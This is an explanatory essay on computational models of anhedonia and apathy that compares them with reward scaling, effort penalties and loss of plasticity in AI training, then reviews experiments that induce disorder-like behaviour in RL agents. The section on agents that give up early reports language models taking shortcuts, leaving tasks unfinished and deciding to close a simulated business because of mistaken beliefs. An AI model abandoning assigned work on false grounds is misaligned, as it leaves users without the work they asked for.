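Questionnaires don't always separate apathy from anhedonia. Bonnelle, Veromann and colleagues (2015), in *Characterization of reward and effort mechanisms in apathy*, found that apathy in the general population was distinct from depression and anhedonia, and that apathetic people experienced effort as more burdensome when the reward was small. But *The effect of apathy and compulsivity on planning and stopping* (2022) found that answers about emotional apathy, social apathy and anhedonia formed a single dimension. People who scored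 high on it put more unnecessary effort into the study's task by searching too often, so apathy doesn't always reduce effort.

### Small rewards and slow learning

Huys and Browning give several reasons why someone might turn down an invitation to a party.

| What differs | Why the person declines |
|---|---|
| Reward is weaker | The last party was no fun |
| Effort costs more | The last party was fun but exhausting |
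| Learning is slower | The last party was unexpectedly fun, but the person still expects not to enjoy the next one |
| Another need dominates | A party won't help with a worry about work |
| Expectations are bleak | The person likes the idea of a party but expects rejection and panic attacks |

The refusal looks the same in every case. Most computational studies have tried to distinguish weak reward from slow learning, using a learning rule that includes reward sensitivity (ρ):

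V ← V + α(ρr − V)

If the value starts at 0 and the same reward of 1 keeps coming, the value after n rewards is

V = ρ(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

Reward sensitivity therefore sets the level at which the value settles, and the learning rate α sets how quickly it reaches that level. The table compares a typical learner with one who learns slowly and one who is less sensitive to reward.

| Rewards so far | Typical (α = 0.3, ρ = 1) | Slow (α = 0.1, ρ = 1) | Less sensitive (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.5) |
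|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

After five rewards, the slow learner and the less sensitive learner are almost indistinguishable. After thirty, the slow learner has nearly caught up with the typical learner, which the less sensitive learner never does. When the reward stops, the slow learner's value is still 0.57 after five omissions, while the less sensitive learner's has dropped to 0.08.

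Researchers observe choices rather than values, so even longer experiments can't separate ρ from the inverse temperature β when values start at zero. Halving either one has the same effect, because softmax choices depend on ρ and β only through their product. A person with β = 4 and ρ = 0.5 chooses exactly like one with β = 2 and ρ = 1.

Researchers can learn more by using tasks that also require effort, because ρ scales reward but not effort. If a person weighs a reward r against an effort c, the choice depends on β(ρr − c). By varying r and c separately, researchers can estimate βρ and the weight on effort, then compare them to find how strongly the person responds to reward relative to effort. Ratings of pleasure would also help, if people report them accurately.

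### Evidence for weak reward

The best-known evidence for low reward sensitivity comes from *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013), which combined six datasets, totalling 392 sessions from 313 people. On each trial, a mouth appeared on a cartoon face for a tenth of a second, and participants reported whether it was long (13 millimetres) or short (11.5 millimetres). Correct answers earned a reward 75% of the time for one length and only 30% for the other, but nobody told the participants this. People who respond to reward gradually come to favour the more often rewarded answer when they are unsure.

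Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, those who reported more anhedonia had lower ρ, but learning rates showed no clear relation to anhedonia. This matters for theories that attribute anhedonia to dopamine, because if dopamine carries the prediction error, weakening the signal by a constant factor has the same effect as lowering α. A low dose of the drug pramipexole, which probably reduces bursts of dopamine, did seem to lower α rather than ρ, though that experiment had only 24 participants.

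The result is less firm than its influence suggests. The estimates of ρ and α were negatively correlated (−0.41), partly because a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. When Huys and colleagues compared depressed patients with healthy people, a model in which the groups differed in ρ fitted the data much better than one in which they differed in α, but neither fitted clearly better than a model with no difference. They also acknowledge that β could replace ρ exactly in their model, so people with anhedonia may have chosen less consistently rather than valued the rewards less.

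### Evidence for slow learning

In a study of psychotherapy, *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, Brown, Zhu and colleagues (2021) had 69 people with depression and 32 without it learn which of two images was more likely to bring the larger reward. Among the people with depression, those with greater anhedonia tended to have a lower learning rate and a higher sensitivity to outcomes, whereas the 2013 study had found lower sensitivity.

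A low α combined with a high ρ can also arise when a model fits the same choices by trading one parameter against the other. Brown and colleagues checked that they could estimate the parameters independently, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Neither association appeared when they included the participants without depression. The published estimate for the learning rate, −0.14, lies outside its interval of −0.12 to −0.03, so its size is unreliable.

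In the follow-up, 28 of the patients completed 12 weeks of cognitive behavioural therapy, and those whose symptoms improved more also showed a larger rise in their learning rate for rewards. However, the interval for this effect only just excluded zero, and the study had no untreated group of patients, so it can't show that therapy caused the rise.

### What the larger comparisons show

*Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) combined 48 studies covering 3,154 participants. The table gives the difference between healthy and depressed groups in standard deviations. A positive number means that healthy people responded more to reward or learned better from it.

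| Type of test | Studies | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring the better-paid answer when unsure | 6 | 0.64 |
| Learning from feedback | 20 | 0.35 |
| Choosing between options with stated rewards and costs | 9 | 0.31 |
| Responding faster for reward | 12 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| All studies | 48 | 0.35 |

An overall difference of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen healthy person would do better than a randomly chosen depressed person about 60% of the time. The true difference may be smaller, because some studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. The average study had 33 people per group but would have needed 133 to reliably detect a difference of this size. Tests like the one with the cartoon mouths showed the largest difference, which supports the 2013 findings about depression. But in the 18 studies that reported anhedonia scores, those scores did not explain why some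 studies found larger differences than others.

Pike and Robinson (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, compared fitted parameters from 27 articles. In a conventional analysis, patients' β was 0.215 standard deviations lower than controls'. Because the articles had used different tasks and models, Pike and Robinson then simulated each participant's choices on the same five tasks and fitted the same set of models to them. The difference in β shrank to 0.003. Patients' learning rate for rewards was only 0.021 lower, while their learning rate for punishments was 0.107 higher.

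This is evidence against a general loss of reward sensitivity in mood and anxiety disorders, but not strong evidence about anhedonia. Many of the patients may not have had anhedonia, and the method recovered differences in sensitivity poorly. The simulated choices are also reliable only if the original models can predict behaviour in tasks the participants never did.

*Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (Ramaswamy, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) tested anhedonia more directly, screening 1,000 people online and selecting 111 with high anhedonia and 95 with almost none. Participants chose repeatedly among three options whose chances of bringing a win, a loss or both kept changing. The anhedonic group had slightly higher average reward sensitivity (5.89 against 5.53) and a slightly higher learning rate for rewards (0.48 against 0.45), but neither difference was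 reliable. The data were about five times more probable if the groups had the same reward sensitivity than if they differed, and about three times more probable if they had the same learning rate than if they differed.

The model recovered reward sensitivity very accurately in simulations, so poor measurement is an unlikely reason for the null result. The study's main limitation is that its participants came from an online panel rather than a clinic. Anhedonia might also affect responses to food, company or music more than responses to tokens in a game.

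Two other recent studies found differences. Sahni, Frey and McCabe (2025), in *Anhedonia is associated with computational impairments in reward and effort learning*, had 155 people aged 16 to 25 learn which shapes led to pictures of puppies rather than adult dogs, and which required 35 button presses rather than 60. People who reported less pleasure from experiences learned less well in both the reward and effort tasks and chose more randomly. More random choices mean a lower β, but in the reward task a lower ρ would look the same. Duda, Cannon and colleagues (2026), in *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations About the Statistics*, found that people with more anhedonia began a card game expecting its odds to change less often. Their symptoms were unrelated to ordinary learning rates or β. People who expect little change have less reason to learn from a good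 experience, so this expectation may make them appear to be slow learners.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Robinson and Chase (2017) review earlier work in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders* and list "reduced reward sensitivity" as a reduced learning rate for rewards, so the same effect can appear as weak reward in one paper and slow learning in another. *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies* (2024) adds that researchers may mistake a different strategy for a different learning rate. Together, the studies support a modest reduction in how much reward influences depressed people's choices, but they don't establish whether ρ, α or β is responsible, or that the reduction is specific to anhedonia.

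### The price of effort

A person might value a reward normally and still not think it worth the effort. In *A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* (Valton, Mkrtchian and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a tree with 3, 6, 9 or 12 apples and decided whether to squeeze a grip to earn them. The squeeze took between 20% and 80% of the person's maximum strength. The study included 41 people with depression, 46 who had recovered from it, and 93 who had never had it, some of whom had a close relative with depression.

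People with current or past depression accepted fewer offers. To find out why, Valton and colleagues fitted a model that can be written in simplified form as

log-odds of accepting = K + ρr − cost of effort

where K is a general tendency to accept, whatever the offer. The table shows how a fall in K differs from a fall in ρ, using made-up values of K = 1, ρ = 0.3 per apple and an effort cost of 2.

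| | Accepts 3 apples | Accepts 12 apples |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 48% | 93% |
| K lower by 1 | 25% | 83% |
| ρ halved | 37% | 69% |

Here, a lower K has its largest effect on the small offer, while a lower ρ mainly reduces acceptance of the large one. In the experiment, participants with current or past depression had a lower K but did not differ from the others in their sensitivity to reward or effort.

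Valton and colleagues suggest that a low K may reflect people's doubt that they can manage the effort, even though participants in every group succeeded on more than 80% of the hardest squeezes. If so, scheduling activities in advance, as some therapies do, may help because the person then acts on a plan rather than on how they feel at the time. People who had recovered from depression also had a low K, which may therefore precede depression or be a lasting effect of it.

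The same approach gives a different result in Parkinson's disease. *Impaired reward sensitivity in Parkinson's depression is unresponsive to dopamine treatment* (2025) found that depressed patients with Parkinson's were unwilling to work because they were less sensitive to reward, with no difference in K or sensitivity to effort. *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* (2026) suggests that anhedonia may also affect how people combine effort and reward. Effort already spent normally reduces brain responses to a gain, but it did not do so in anhedonic participants. Low willingness to work therefore seems to have more than one cause, even among people with the same diagnosis.

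### Repeating too little

Another explanation starts from the limits of memory. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, showed that people simplify their decisions by relying on actions they use often, at the price of ignoring some details of the situation. Bari, Krystal and colleagues (2024), in *Computationally-informed insights into anhedonia and treatment by κ-opioid receptor antagonism*, applied this idea to the cartoon mouths. For a person with limited memory, the best policy is

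π(a|s) ∝ P(a) exp(βQ(s, a))

where P(a) is how often the person takes action a in any situation, and β is larger for people with more capacity.

In one version of the task, correct answers earned a reward 60% of the time for one mouth and 20% for the other, and each mouth appeared on half the trials. Someone who always identified the mouth correctly would earn an average of 0.4 rewards per trial. Someone who ignored the face and always gave the more often rewarded answer would earn 0.3, and someone who guessed at random would earn 0.2. When the mouths are hard to tell apart, repeating the more often rewarded answer is efficient because it earns more than guessing without using more memory.

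In an online sample of 100 people, those with more anhedonia used their memory less efficiently but did not use less of it. In the fitted model, they were slower to develop a tendency to repeat their usual answer, but their β was no lower. Eight weeks of treatment with a drug that blocks κ-opioid receptors increased both memory use and efficiency in patients compared with a placebo. Bari and colleagues therefore think only the gain in efficiency is related to anhedonia.

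This challenges the 2013 result. In the earlier model, a higher ρ also produced more repetition, so a weak tendency to repeat could have looked like low sensitivity to reward. Bari and colleagues also reanalysed data from what appear to be the same 23 depressed patients and 25 healthy people, plus 18 patients with bipolar disorder, and again found lower efficiency without lower memory use. However, their model couldn't recover the learning rate for rewards, so they can't rule out slow learning.

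### Describing anhedonia without explaining it

Even a firm finding that anhedonic people have a low ρ would not explain what causes it. Huys and Browning complain that most models show people behaving "as if" rewards were smaller without explaining why. The evidence that rewards give these people less pleasure is mixed. People with depression or anhedonia don't consistently rate pleasant tastes and smells lower than others do, but their responses to pictures and films are more reliably reduced. The pleasure of a film depends on what it means to the viewer, so the cause may be in how people construct a reward rather than in how they sense it.

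One unmet need may weaken the reward from meeting another. In the set-point models of addiction, reward is the amount by which an outcome brings the body closer to balance. Huys and Browning extend this to several needs, including social ones. Suppose a person is 2 units short of company and a party would supply 1 unit. If their other needs are met, the party reduces their distance from balance from 2 to 1, for a reward of 1. If they are also 4 units short of success at work, the distance falls only from √(2² + 4²) = 4.47 to √(1² + 4²) = 4.12, for a reward of 0.35. The party relieves just as much loneliness but gives roughly a third of the reward. On this account, it may help more to treat the worry about work than to encourage the person to go to parties.

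Beliefs can have a similar effect. When people ask themselves whether they would enjoy a party, they imagine what it would lead to. Suppose a good thought counts as +1 and a bad one as −1. One person follows a good thought with another good one 90% of the time and a bad thought with another bad one only 10% of the time. For a second person, these figures are reversed. Over many thoughts, the first person's average is +0.8 and the second's is −0.8, even if both would enjoy the party equally. Similarly, a person who believes that no action leads to their goal gets no reward from progress. In both cases, the learning rule can be working normally, and the fault is in the person's model of the world.

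These accounts explain more than a low ρ does, but they are proposals illustrated with worked examples. Researchers could test the first by resolving a person's worry about work and seeing whether unrelated pleasures become more rewarding.

### Weak reward in a language model's training

Language model training has no general equivalent of low ρ, because the usual method removes the scale of the reward. Group relative policy optimization calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the standard deviation. Both shrink along with the reward, so multiplying every reward by ρ leaves the advantages unchanged. If one answer in four succeeds and the others earn 0, the successful answer's advantage is 1.73 whether success earns 1 or 0.1.

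The exception is an extremely small reward, because many programs add a constant such as 0.0001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, a reward of 0.0001 would give the successful answer an advantage of about 0.52 instead of 1.73.

Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommended leaving out the division because it gives extra weight to problems that are very easy or very hard. Without it, a reward of 0.1 produces an advantage ten times smaller than a reward of 1 does. But Adam, a widely used method for updating the weights, divides each step by a running measure of the size of recent gradients, which largely cancels the difference if every reward in training is ten times smaller.

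Standardisation can even make a model too sensitive to reward. Scores of 0.501, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the extra 0.001 is noise in the reward model, the training algorithm reinforces a meaningless difference as strongly as a real success.

Learning stops when all the scores in a group are equal, which is much more common than a reward of 0.0001. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of eight answers has identical scores with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when p is 0.5 but 92% when p is 0.01, so the model learns very slowly from hard problems even though its learning rate hasn't changed. To avoid this, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards groups with identical scores and samples more problems until the batch is full.

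It would be misleading to call this anhedonia, because the model is still sensitive to success. A single correct answer in a group of wrong ones would produce a strong update. The problem is that the model has had no correct answers to learn from so far, which easier problems or more attempts can correct.

### Reward that competes with a penalty

The size of the reward matters again when something else is measured on the same scale. One example is the penalty λD for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the best policy is

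π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(r/λ)

where π_ref is the starting model. If the starting model gives the right answer only 1% of the time, wrong answers earn 0 and λ is 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Reward for the right answer | Probability of the right answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% |

A weak reward barely changes the model's behavior. The formula has the same form as the one Bari and colleagues use for people with limited memory, except that the starting model replaces the person's usual actions and 1/λ replaces β. The match is only partial because a person's usual actions change with experience, while the starting model stays fixed.

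The effect also depends on where the penalty enters the calculation. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced group relative policy optimization, standardised the rewards first and added the penalty separately, so making every reward ten times smaller doesn't weaken the rewards relative to the penalty.

A penalty for effort normally enters the score before standardisation, so it can have a large effect. Suppose developers subtract 0.2 for a long attempt to save computing time. In a group of four answers, one works through the problem and succeeds, and the other three give up immediately. If the reward for success is 1, the scores are 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, and the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73. If the reward is 0.1, the scores are −0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage is −1.73. After standardisation, a net loss of only 0.1 discourages trying as strongly as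 the net gain of 0.8 encouraged it.

More generally, an attempt that costs c and earns a reward R with probability p is worth making only when p is greater than c/R. With a cost of 0.2, the model should try problems it has more than a 20% chance of solving when R is 1, but only those with more than a 40% chance when R is 0.5. Doubling the cost has the same effect on this threshold as halving the reward.

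This is the mechanism in AI training that comes closest to the weak reward that the 2013 study proposed for anhedonia. An agent trained this way could skip solvable problems because success counts for too little relative to effort. Simulated agents with an explicit effort cost work on the same principle. If the designers wanted the agent to try, the fault is in the task. Unlike a psychiatrist, they can look up both R and c in the code and change either one.

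### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Slow learning has a more literal counterpart in neural networks. Many networks use units that sum their weighted inputs and output the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise. For example, a unit that outputs 2x − 1 when this is positive, for inputs x between 0 and 1, responds to any x above 0.5. If a large update changes the −1 to −3, the sum is negative for every possible input, so the unit always outputs zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the output, so the training algorithm has no gradient to correct them with. The unit stays inactive whatever the reward, unless its inputs change.

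*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) called a unit dormant if its average activity was close to zero compared with the rest of its layer. The number of dormant units grew as agents learned to play video games. Periodically resetting these units helped the networks retain their ability to learn.

Losing this capability is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained networks to distinguish one pair of image categories after another. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a linear network's accuracy. In a later version, published in *Nature* in 2024, reinforcement learning agents also lost plasticity. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units prevented the loss.

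A lack of reward can contribute to loss of plasticity. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, found that networks became slower to fit new targets as training went on, and that this did the most damage in tasks where reward was rare. An agent that spends a long time learning to predict zero may be poorly prepared to learn when a reward comes. Loss of plasticity most resembles anhedonia here, because a history without reward impairs later learning from reward.

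In general, though, the name "anhedonia" doesn't fit. A network with many inactive units is also worse at learning to tell cats from dogs, a task that doesn't involve reward. It is more like a person with a general learning difficulty than one who has lost interest in pleasurable activities. The cause also differs from a low learning rate (α), since raising α can't help a unit whose gradient is zero.

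Language models can become hard to train for other reasons. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. After further training, the version that had learned from 3 trillion tokens of text did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the version that had learned from 2.3 trillion. They propose that longer initial training makes the weights more fragile, which is nearly the opposite of units being unable to change, so that later changes damage what the model already knows.

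In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui and colleagues (2025) studied models whose answers became less varied as their scores rose. Once a model gives nearly the same answer to a question every time, the answers in each group nearly always get equal scores, and improvement stops. The model may still be able to learn, but its answers no longer vary enough for it to discover anything better.

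### Agents that give up early

A language model's weights don't change while it is working on a task, so slow learning can't explain why it abandons one. It may have learned in training that effort isn't worthwhile, or it may predict that it will fail. The clearest evidence from 2025 supports predicted failure as the explanation.

The software company Cognition reported in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, was nearly full. It consistently underestimated the remaining space and often had plenty left. When Cognition enabled a million-token window but used no more than 200,000 tokens of it, the model behaved normally. The tasks and their rewards had not changed, so the model had been stopping because of its mistaken estimate.

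A mistaken belief also led a model to give up in *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which Backlund and Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly assumed that an order had arrived, so it didn't restock the machine. After several days without sales, it decided to close the business, although the simulation had no way to do this and continued to charge a daily fee. The model resembled the person in Huys and Browning's account who sees no path to the goal. But one episode doesn't show a lasting tendency, and the same model made a good profit in other runs.

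Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported a more systematic decline in effort in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. As the puzzles got harder, the models wrote longer chains of thought up to a point, and then wrote less, even though they had not reached their length limit. One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n discs between pegs. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 discs. Alex Lawsen replied that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the full list of moves would be too long, and that some of the other puzzles had no solution, so stopping early was sensible in those cases.

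Models can also abandon a good idea while still working on the task. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models often switched approaches before exploring the last one far enough. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one correct line of thought. Making switches less likely as the model wrote improved its accuracy without further training. The models seemed to lack persistence, but they were not avoiding work, because they went on to spend more effort on the new approaches.

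There isn't yet enough evidence to call any of these cases anhedonia. To justify the term, researchers would have to hold the chance of success and the available space constant while varying how much success is worth and how much work it takes, as Valton and colleagues did with apples. A model with weak reward sensitivity would respond less than other models to an increase in reward. A model with a low K would turn down more tasks at every level of reward, even when it correctly estimated that it had the space and ability to finish them.

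## Experiments that induce disorders in artificial agents

Some researchers build a suspected fault into an agent and then observe its behaviour, so they know the cause in advance, which a psychiatrist rarely does. But if they add a reward for some behaviour and the agent then does it, the agent has only learned its task. We learn more from these experiments when the agent does something its reward did not favour.

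### A drug in the game of Snake

In the video game Snake, the player steers a snake around a grid to eat seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a second food, which they called a drug. A seed was worth 20 points. The drug was worth k times as much but made the snake u cells longer, which made it harder to steer.

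They presented this as an extension of Redish's model of cocaine, but their drug is an ordinary reward. It doesn't keep the prediction error above zero, so the error can fall to zero once the agent has learned the drug's value.

They counted an agent as addicted if the drug left it with a worse future than a seed would, yet the agent still valued the drug more. If r is the reward for a seed, this means

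V(after drug) < V(after seed), but kr + γV(after drug) > r + γV(after seed)

The second inequality only tests which action brings the larger return, so an agent with accurate values would count as addicted whenever an immediate gain outweighs a later loss, like someone who eats dessert knowing there will be another plate to wash.

Behzadan and colleagues then derived a condition that guarantees this preference. On an n × n grid, a snake of starting length L₀ has room to eat at most n² − L₀ seeds, which limits how much the future can be worth. The agent is certain to prefer the drug if

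(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

They also required k to be smaller than u, so that the drug pays less than seeds do for each cell of growth.

Their strongest test used k = 6, u = 8, γ = 0.9, n = 8 and L₀ = 4. These values make the left side 5.6 and the right side 60, so the condition fails, contrary to the paper's claim. To meet it, k would have to be above 55. Since u must be larger still, a single drug would lengthen the snake by at least 56 cells on a board with 60 free.

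The condition is sufficient but not necessary for an agent to prefer the drug, and it is far too strict because it ignores the discounting of later seeds. Suppose the snake eats a seed every five steps, which is about the average distance between two random cells on this board. At γ = 0.9, all later seeds together are worth 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁰ + …, or about 1.4 seeds now. Eating a seed is therefore worth about 2.4 seeds in total, while the drug alone is worth 6. The agent should take the drug even if that ended the game at once.

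Without discounting, seeds are the better choice for a snake that can fill the board, because they give 20 points per cell of growth and the drug gives 15. If an agent chose the drug, the fault would be in the task, because the researchers wanted the highest total score but trained the agent on discounted rewards.

The agents didn't clearly show even this preference, since they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds and the difference was not significant. They scored lower than agents for which the drug had no effect, but longer snakes are harder to steer, so we would expect lower scores even without addiction. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may simply have settled on a mediocre strategy.

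### Unequal memory for wins and losses

In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2019) changed how agents remembered reward without changing the reward itself. Their agents stored separate values for wins and losses and used the sum to make choices. Four parameters set how strongly an agent weighed each new win or loss and how much of each old value it kept at every update. The "addiction" agent kept all of its old value for wins but only half of its old value for losses.

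With repeated halving and a learning rate α, the stored value of an average loss L settles at αL/(0.5 + α), which is only 17% of L when α is 0.1. In the Iowa Gambling Task, one of the tests, players draw cards from good and bad decks. A bad deck pays 100 on every card but loses 125 on average, and a good one pays 50 and loses 25. Their true values are −25 and +25, but at that learning rate this agent would value them at about 79 and 46. In the experiment, the "addiction" agent stayed with the decks that had the larger wins, despite their larger losses. The fault is in the learning method, because the rewards were correct but the agent stored them inaccurately.

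Lin and colleagues also compared agents on 100 randomly generated gambles. The "addiction" agent beat the standard learning methods only about 10% of the time. But a reference agent with no disorder, which halved both its old wins and its old losses, won only 24% of the time, so forgetting alone caused much of the poor performance.

The same bias could help in one environment and harm in another. A "chronic pain" agent, which remembered losses fully and gave wins less weight, had the highest average score in one version of the card game, but in Pac-Man it hid in a corner far from the ghosts and ignored the food in front of it. In a version of Pac-Man where rewards and penalties could swap signs every ten games, several disordered agents did better than the standard agent with separate values. One was the "ADHD" agent, which kept only a fifth of its old values at each update. Forgetting quickly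 is useful when what an agent learned earlier becomes wrong, so we can't judge from a parameter value alone whether an agent has a pathology.

### Losing connections

In depression, brain cells in some regions seem to lose some of the small protrusions through which they connect. In *Simulated synapse loss induces depression-like behaviors in deep reinforcement learning*, Chalmers, Duarte and colleagues (2024) imitated this loss in a small neural network that steered an agent around a room. The agent earned a large reward for reaching a required goal, which ended the episode. It could collect small optional rewards on the way and lost points if it touched a hazard. Healthy and "depressed" agents had the same rewards, but each update to a depressed agent's network also shrank every connection in proportion to its strength, a procedure called weight decay.

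The depressed agents still reached the required goal every time and learned to do so faster. But they collected only about one optional reward per episode, while the healthy agents collected almost two. When an optional reward took one extra action to reach, the healthy agents strongly preferred to fetch it and the depressed agents slightly preferred to skip it. The depressed agents' values also fell more steeply with distance from the goal, although both groups used a discount factor γ of 0.9. The depressed agents became wary of a hazard up to two steps too early.

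A single connection is enough to illustrate why decay might have these effects. Suppose the connection's strength w should predict a reward of 1 that is relevant to a fraction f of the agent's experiences. Learning pulls w toward 1 and decay, with strength d, pulls it toward 0. They balance at

w = 2f/(2f + d)

At the experiment's decay strength of 0.003, w is 0.997 for a reward relevant to half of all experiences but only 0.40 for one relevant to one in a thousand. The required goal was always in the same place, while the optional rewards appeared at random, so the agent met each arrangement of them less often. The rare reward in this example keeps producing a positive prediction error of 0.6, somewhat as Redish's drug does, but decay undoes each correction, so its value stays too low instead of growing without limit.

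Chalmers and colleagues compared decay with four other explanations of depression: a prediction error cut to a tenth of its size, more weight on penalties than on rewards, steeper discounting, and more random choice. Only decay produced all four effects they were looking for: anhedonia, generalised avoidance, steeper discounting and more exploration. The comparison is somewhat biased towards decay, because they chose its strength after trying a range of values but tested each alternative at a single setting.

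Their measure of exploration can also be misleading. They converted the agents' values into softmax probabilities, although neither the healthy nor the depressed agents chose actions that way. Halving every value has the same effect on softmax as halving β, so an agent with smaller values seems to explore more even if its behaviour is no more random.

The depressed agents seem to have lost complex behaviour more than interest in reward. In a room without hazards or optional rewards, they did slightly better than the healthy agents. Mild decay also improved performance in the full task, and engineers often use it for that purpose. Deleting connections at random, by contrast, made agents worse even at reaching the required goal.

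When Chalmers and colleagues removed the decay, the agent's rate of reward first dropped, then climbed back to its original level as the agent relearned the task. They point out that the agent would not have recovered in an empty room. Restoring the connections made better behaviour possible, but the agent still needed rewards to learn from.

### Rewards that discourage success

Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024), in *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained agents to reach a moving goal on a 10 × 10 grid without hitting moving obstacles. At each step, the program calculated "appraisals", measures based on a psychological theory of emotion, such as how close the goal was and what share of the obstacles was out of view. The researchers added different combinations of these to the reward and compared the resulting behaviour with psychiatric disorders.

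In one study, an agent turned away from obstacles and got stuck in corners, which the researchers compared with anxiety. It won 37% of its games, against 79% for an ordinary agent. Another agent kept circling along the walls, which they compared with OCD, and won 48%. But the reward included a penalty of up to nearly 0.2 per step for being close to the goal, which gave both agents an incentive to stay away. An agent would lose almost 2 points by spending ten steps beside the goal, while a win earned about 1 at most.

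### Seven disorders from single changes

A follow-up experiment in July 2026 used simpler changes. Its author altered one term in the reward for each of six disorders, and the discount factor for a seventh, impulsivity. The author trained agents at four strengths of each change, usually with ten runs per condition, for a total of 1,375 runs. The figures below for mania, OCD and depression come from a small grid with a strip of lava across it.

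| Disorder | Change | Measure | Ordinary agent | Weakest to strongest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | Penalty for threats in view | Choice of a richer goal beside lava | 73% | 43%, 20%, 10%, 0% |
| Mania | Penalty for threats out of view | Games ending in death | 0% | 0%, 0%, 26%, 70% |
| OCD | Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Rate of checking | 0% | 0%, 16%, 26%, 29% |
| Depression | Cost for each forward move | Share of actions that are forward moves | 77% | 76%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
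| Impulsivity | Lower discount factor | Choice of a smaller, nearer reward | 46% | 61%, 56%, 100%, 94% |
| Addiction | Bonus for each step on a "drug" tile | Time on the tile | 0% | 2%, 0%, 50%, 76% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Penalty on a tile on the short route | Distance from that tile | 2.2 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.9, 5.8 |

The paper overstates its results when it describes all seven responses as graded and steadily increasing. Impulsivity and addiction both dip along the way, depression appears almost all at once, and the mania penalty caused no deaths in one of the four grids. The planned analysis was to include only runs that succeeded at least half the time, but the most manic agents in two grids died in every game, so none of them could have met that rule.

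The four control groups were an ordinary agent, an agent with random noise added to the part of its network that estimates value, an agent that earned a bonus for novelty, and an agent that received the appraisals with no change to its reward. None developed the symptoms, so the added terms caused them. A test with a shuffled threat signal also showed that anxious avoidance depended on the timing of the penalty as well as its size. The evidence for mania was weaker.

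The checking bonus took three attempts to design. The first penalised uncertainty, but this made agents check less because it encouraged them to act decisively. The second, a fixed bonus for each return to the checkpoint, had no effect when small and trapped the agent in an endless loop when large. The final version halves the bonus after each return. At a strength of 0.4, the successive bonuses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.8.

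The author chose strengths that increased checking while still letting the agent finish its task, so the gradual rise in the table is partly a result of that choice. The final version also removes uncertainty as a cause of checking. The agent goes back because each return is rewarded, whereas a woman who keeps going back to the stove may doubt what she saw.

### Comparing the symptoms with the reward

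Like the drug in Snake, the addiction term is an ordinary reward without Redish's floor on the prediction error. An agent that stays on the drug tile collects a bonus b on every step, much as the boat kept collecting power-ups by circling. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these bonuses have a total discounted value of up to 100b.

The agent could instead walk to a goal in the opposite corner. The experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of simple test environments. Under MiniGrid's standard rules, published by the Farama Foundation, reaching a goal gives a reward of 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the time limit used. If the same rule applies here, the reward for reaching the goal is never more than 1. The table compares this with the value of staying on the drug tile for 100 steps or for a very long game.

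| Bonus per step | Value over 100 steps | Value in a very long game | Time agents spent on the tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 1 | 2% |
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 6.3 | 10 | 76% |

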